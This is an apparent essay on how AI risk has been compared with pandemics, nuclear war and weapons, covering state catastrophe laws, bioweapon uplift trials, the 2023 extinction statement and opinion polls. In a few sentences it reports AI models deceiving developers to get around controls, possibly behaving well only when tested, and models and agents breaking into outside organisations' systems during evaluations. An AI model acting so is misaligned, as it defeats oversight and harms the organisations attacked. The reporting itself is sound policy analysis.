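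These laws set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than FHI did. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would exceed California's threshold about 16 million times over. One advantage of the low threshold is that courts would still be able to act after a disaster that just met it, which they could not do after the larger one. Another is that a model that had helped to kill 60 people would be a useful warning of what a more capable one might do.

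Both state definitions still reflect the older list's focus on large-scale disasters. SB 53 counts harm from a single incident, so it excludes the slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes. A thousand separate AI-assisted frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total without reaching the threshold. Loss of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or injure enough people or destroy enough property. SB 53 partly makes up for this by separately requiring developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls. Those reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

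In both states, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the only case in which the law treats an AI system that follows a person's instructions as a source of catastrophe. For these weapons, it is enough that the model helps. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely on its own, so that part of the definition does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step to disable a hospital.

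### Who wrote the definitions

These measures have many links to the multi-hazard centres, of varying strength. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a large part in drafting Biden's order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had previously worked at FHI, and RAND has a division that studies AI, biological threats and climate change together. One of the three sponsors of SB 53 was the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive, Nick Beckstead, co-wrote the 2014 chapter for Britain's chief scientific adviser. In Europe, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had co-written *Future Proof* with Ord and others, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code of practice.

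The RAISE Act has no similar documented link. New York legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Much of its definition follows the California bill that OpenAI opposed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored that bill, but the Center works only on AI.

These connections show that people from the centres were involved, but not who chose the wording, which can be traced through earlier documents. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to examine how their systems might "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They also promised to look at cyberattacks and at models that copy themselves. Nearly the same list appears in a code of conduct that the G7 countries issued that October, then in the introductory text of the EU's AI Act. The European code therefore took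 the weapons risks from the law it was written to explain.

Some of the concern about weapons came from outside FHI. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company reported that they had switched the goal of a drug-design program to finding toxic molecules, and that it produced 40,000 candidates in six hours. They did this for a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Security officials had used those categories for decades and did not get them from FHI.

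The grouping influenced these laws mostly through people and through the idea that AI belongs with mass-casualty threats. The specific criterion, whether a model makes weapons easier to obtain, comes at least as much from AI companies and existing security policy as from the grouping.

### Does AI help a novice?

Applying that measure requires estimating *uplift*, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other tools. In the usual experiment, researchers give one group an AI model and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare the results.

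The first trials found little benefit from access to a language model. In a RAND study published in January 2024, about a dozen small teams spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary biological attack, and experts judged whether the plans could work. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams without one. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised answer accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, although critics thought OpenAI's significance test was too strict for a study meant to give early warning.

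The 2025 results were more worrying. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a test of practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In May Anthropic published a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Partly because of this result, Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 precautions to the model. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had definite proof that the precautions were necessary.

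Two larger studies in early 2026 got different results, one with problems solved on a computer and the other with laboratory work. In the first, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations gave novices biological problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. In the second, Active Site, a research group, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks, with or without AI, on harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without.

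The studies measured different things. A model can explain a method, but a beginner still has to notice that the cells in a dish look wrong. Willis and colleagues had warned in 2024 that "the path from knowledge to practice is long and difficult." The laboratory result is also less reassuring than it looks, because its percentages amount to about four successes in one group and five in the other. The trial was probably too small to detect even a doubling of successes with AI. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those available now.

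Even with a precise measurement, regulators would still have to decide how large an increase in risk is too much. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan for an attack and, with a sound plan, a 2% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 0.4%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and does not change the second, the overall chance is 1.6%. An official could say that the model has quadrupled the risk, or that 98% of attempts would still fail. "Expert-level assistance" in SB 53 and "lowering barriers" in the European code do not specify a limit. The acceptable increase also depends on how many people would try, which no trial can measure.

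### Why weapons became the measure

One explanation for the emphasis on CBRN weapons is that they gave regulators something to test. Uplift trials have control groups, and specialists in biological weapons can judge the answers. Almost every government already agrees that terrorists should not have such weapons, whatever its views on superintelligence. The thresholds also led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards in 2025. It is hard to name a loss-of-control test that had a comparable effect on a product that year.

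The less flattering explanation is that officials and companies concentrated on misuse because it was easier to test. Misuse also fits existing categories, since a case in which a model helps a terrorist involves a criminal, a weapon and victims. A model that pursues its own goals does not fit them, and it may behave well when it recognises a test. It was easier to describe AI as an aid to familiar threats, as the RAND assessment and the British register both did.

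The texts only partly support this second account. Loss of control appears in Biden's order, in SB 53 and in the European code, which describes it at greater length than weapons. Since 2023, companies have also tested whether models can copy themselves and work without help. But these rules lack an agreed point at which a loss-of-control result should stop a release. The clearest evidence of distraction would be cuts to loss-of-control research to pay for uplift trials, and there is no sign that anybody made them.

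The first explanation has weakened with time. After three years of trials, nobody can say how much a current model would help a novice in a laboratory, and Anthropic has found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. The risk from weapons was easier to agree on than loss of control, but it is much harder to measure than the laws imply. The best case for choosing weapons in 2023 is that companies needed to start somewhere, and that stronger security for a model's weights is useful whichever danger turns out to be real.

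Hacking has since become the easier thing to measure, because testers can let a model attempt the attack without volunteers or a laboratory. Tests meant to measure misuse have also produced some of the best evidence so far about loss of control, which has blurred the line between the two dangers. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of their usefulness to hackers, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also under evaluation.

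## How the comparison was used in public

The comparison between AI and other catastrophes reached voters in a simpler form than Britain's risk register or SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which few of them have read. The most prominent example was a single sentence that Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It does not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, or what governments should do about it.

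Leaving all this out made the statement easier to sign. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for a six-month pause, so anyone who thought a pause unworkable had a reason not to sign. Signers of the new statement had to agree only that the problem was important. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

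Experts on other hazards signed too, which gave the comparison some authority. They included Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN; Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter; and Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to expecting a sudden takeover. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also signed, and she later argued that an AI catastrophe could build up gradually.

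In a forum post announcing the statement, the Center for AI Safety said it hoped to bring existential risk from AI "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Huw Price had a similar hope when he helped to found CSER in 2012. He relied on a university's reputation, whereas the Center relied on famous signatories and a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which people already took seriously.

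### Equal priority or equal danger

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was stronger than the statement. It described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the statement is about how much effort the danger deserves. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe could honestly sign the statement if governments were doing far less about AI.

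The statement also compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, including ones that most people would survive. COVID-19, for example, killed well under 1% of humanity. A signatory could therefore believe that AI is quite unlikely to cause extinction and still think that the possibility deserves as much attention as another pandemic like COVID-19.

Some reports blurred this distinction. TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement* describes the statement as one that "bluntly equates" the danger of AI with that of nuclear war and pandemics. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, referred to reports that AI "poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). The Center's own headline also blurred the distinction. Kashyap Kompella, an industry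 analyst, told TechTarget that such letters contain some hyperbole because they are campaigns to persuade the public. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, defended the proposal as modest, but thought that researchers still had to find out whether the risks were equivalent.

The comparison also divided ordinary readers. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that runs opinion surveys, showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and analysed the comments of the 342 who disagreed with it. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss suggests that people may take the comparison to mean that AI is exactly as important as the other risks, roughly in the same class, or only part of a general portfolio of risks. Someone who rejects the strongest reading might accept the weakest, and might support rules for AI in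 either case.

### Leaving out climate change

Neither the press release nor the forum post explains why climate change was left out, though the release mentions that climate scientists were among the signatories. Readers of the post noticed the omission at once, and they and others proposed several explanations.

One possible reason the Statement on AI Risk leaves out climate change is that climate change is unlikely to kill everyone. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) takes this view of climate change, though it allows that warming might make other extinction threats worse. But this does not explain why the statement includes nuclear war, which Toby Ord thought was as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. The statement also calls its examples "societal-scale risks", which describes climate change too.

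A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's post preferred the nuclear and biological comparisons because those dangers involve fewer actors, are less a part of daily life and may arrive abruptly. This fairly described the AI risk most of the organisers had in mind. It fits less well now that AI is part of daily life, and it has never fit the gradual catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes.

The political explanation has the best evidence. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, a gap of 44 points. The gap was 16 points for pandemics and one point for nuclear war. Naming climate change would have tied AI to the most partisan of the three hazards. Several commenters feared that the left would accuse the signatories of belittling climate change and that the right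 would conclude that AI risk was invented too.

Others thought that leaving out climate change did more harm than including it would have. A list of global priorities without it can look like a political signal to people who regard it as the great danger of the age, and who might otherwise have been allies. In Moss's analysis, 36% of those who disagreed with the statement said that other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. This complaint was more common among younger respondents (43%) than older ones (28%). This shows that the statement lost some people who worry about the climate, but not that mentioning climate change would have won them over. They might have objected to comparing AI with climate change, just as others objected to comparing it with nuclear war.

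A further, non-tactical objection came from the commenter who first raised the omission, who argued that climate change was the one major risk the world was handling well. Governments neglect pandemics between outbreaks, so promising AI the same attention is not very reassuring.

### How the public ranks the hazards

Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement came out. They estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. They also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, but the most common was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. About two-thirds worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all, so many people evidently agreed with a statement about global priorities without being very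 worried about AI.

AI looks less important when people have to choose between hazards. The table also includes a survey from Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which asked people to name three likely causes of extinction without showing them a list.

| Survey | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2023, up to three from a list | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
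| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024, three without a list | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, United States, 2025, up to three from a list | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |

When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose asteroids. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had ranked the extinction risks in almost the opposite order. The statement's organisers were therefore comparing AI with two dangers that most people considered much more serious. The comparison could make people take AI risk more seriously, or it could sound absurd to them.

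British opinion changed around that time. The share of Britons who counted AI among the likeliest causes of extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, and YouGov found that 64% wanted the government to prepare contingency plans for it, up 20 points in a year. The release of ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause came in the same period and may also have contributed. In the United States, Rethink Priorities asked the same question about daily worry in April and again in June, just after the statement. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no change. The statement did not cause immediate alarm, though a few days may have been too short for it to take effect.

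Living through COVID-19 did little to change how Britons saw the risk of extinction from a pandemic. YouGov found that 27% named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction in 2016 and 30% in 2022, a difference within the margin of error. COVID-19 may have taught people that pandemics are real and that humanity survives them. If so, comparing AI with a pandemic may make the danger from AI seem more real but less likely to end in extinction.

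Survey questions can create some of the concern they measure. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were that the human race might end, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned that AI would end it and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Anyone concerned about one cause of extinction should be at least as concerned about extinction in general, so mentioning a cause apparently made extinction easier to imagine.

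### What experiments have tested

Experiments that vary the comparison are hard to find. An ideal one would give some people the statement as published and others a version that mentions only nuclear war, only pandemics, only climate change or no other hazard, then ask everyone how dangerous they think AI is and which policies they support. Moss called for tests of this kind in 2023. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 59% and 64% agreement, researchers would need about 1,500 people per version.

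The closest experiments tested something other than the comparison. In its April 2023 survey, YouGov randomly gave each person one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support for the pause was 57% with a plain question, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when it also gave the critics' side. With about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

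Campaigners have studied which dangers move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

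Trippenbach and colleagues offer some psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy even though nuclear war seems to have the same problems. Trippenbach and colleagues think this was because audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This shared experience helped make the campaign against nuclear weapons possible, and AI campaigners cannot give audiences a similar experience of AI just by mentioning nuclear war.

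The test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician. It also ranked the messages only against one another, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Some of the researchers work for organisations that run public campaigns and favour using everyday concerns to build support for regulation. The researchers do have some behavioural evidence from internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news reports in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots.

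### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has called existential risk a "useless category". In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he objected to grouping exotic scenarios such as AI takeover with nuclear war and climate change. He argued that people can pay attention to and worry about only so much, and that the grouping makes the established dangers seem less urgent.

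Critics in AI ethics were more concerned about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget that too much attention to extinction was like building fallout shelters while people went hungry. Some people also suspected the companies' motives, since large firms can afford heavy regulation more easily than new competitors can. Defenders answered that most signatories were academics with nothing to gain from such rules.

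Huw Price replied to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing, as the title suggests, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be to be taken seriously. This answers the complaint that extinction is speculative, but not the complaint about limited attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of extinction had the effects that critics blame it for. It suggests that ChatGPT could have caused both the rush of investment and the fear of extinction, in which case the fear did not produce the hype. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

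Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed each participant five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

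Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

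One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many tests, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

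However, the experiments could miss some kinds of distraction. Participants could rate both sorts of harm highly, but an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. Finally, they compared AI's possible future harms with its present ones, so they do not settle Pinker's complaint about nuclear war and climate change.

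The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is the obvious example. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the British government had left out the people AI affected most and concentrated on speculative risks. But in the same months the European Union was completing an AI law that mostly regulates present uses, such as hiring and policing. President Biden's executive order on AI covered discrimination as well as weapons. Governments could evidently act on both present harms and speculative risks, though neither case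 shows what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### AI and the Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock gives the public a single measure of danger. It originally represented the danger of nuclear war, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added climate change in 2007. The Bulletin later included AI in its annual statements as one of several disruptive technologies, and gave it much more space after ChatGPT's release.

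In January 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight, and in January 2026 to 85, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin was mostly concerned about armed forces using AI in their decisions, false information spreading faster, and people using AI to design pathogens. Like RAND, it treated AI mainly as something that makes other disasters more likely.

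Because the Clock combines all the hazards in one reading, nobody can tell how many of those five seconds were due to AI, or compare the reading with the one from 1949, when the Clock covered only nuclear war. The Clock is a good way to get newspapers to report on several dangers each January, but it doesn't help readers rank them. A reader who learns that the world is 85 seconds from midnight partly because of AI may well picture a danger like nuclear war, though much of what worries the Bulletin about AI is propaganda.

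### It feels like February 2020

People have also used the pandemic comparison to warn about speed more than death. In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to prepare for AI. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, opened his widely shared online essay *Something Big Is Happening* with the comparison, warning mainly about jobs rather than extinction. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus abroad and almost everyone else carried on as normal.

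The comparison with pandemics explains well why a small effect today may be a poor guide to next year's. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. At the rate Narayan reported for cyber tasks, a similar increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete would take a little over four years. That is slower, but still fast enough to surprise people who judge AI by the last version they tried.

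Epidemiologists had good reason to expect the virus to keep spreading, because each infected person infected several others and almost nobody was immune. AI progress follows no comparable law. It depends on money, chips and new ideas, and could slow if any of these ran short or speed up if AI took over more of the research. People also remember warnings that came true more readily than false alarms, such as the one in 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never became a pandemic. Shumer's warning has held up so far, since AI has kept improving quickly, but the evidence for it came from AI rather than from the virus.

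### Public opinion in 2026

Concern about AI was widespread by autumn 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents in one September poll saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each.

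Most of these people do not want to abandon AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% thought American companies should slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that more people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

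The polls cannot show whether the 2023 statement and similar comparisons raised concern about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll did not ask whether people had seen AI compared with nuclear war or a pandemic, and it had no comparison group of similar people who had not. It also followed a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so many of the 73% may have had misuse in mind. The 73% also does not show a rise from the 46% that YouGov found in April 2023, because YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially* threaten human survival.

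YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better measure of change, comparing results from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups could have read the 2023 statement and the same headlines, so the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does not alone explain why only liberals became more worried. Party politics might, since a Republican administration has spent much of that time promoting American AI. AI may become a partisan issue even though the 2023 statement did not group it with climate change.
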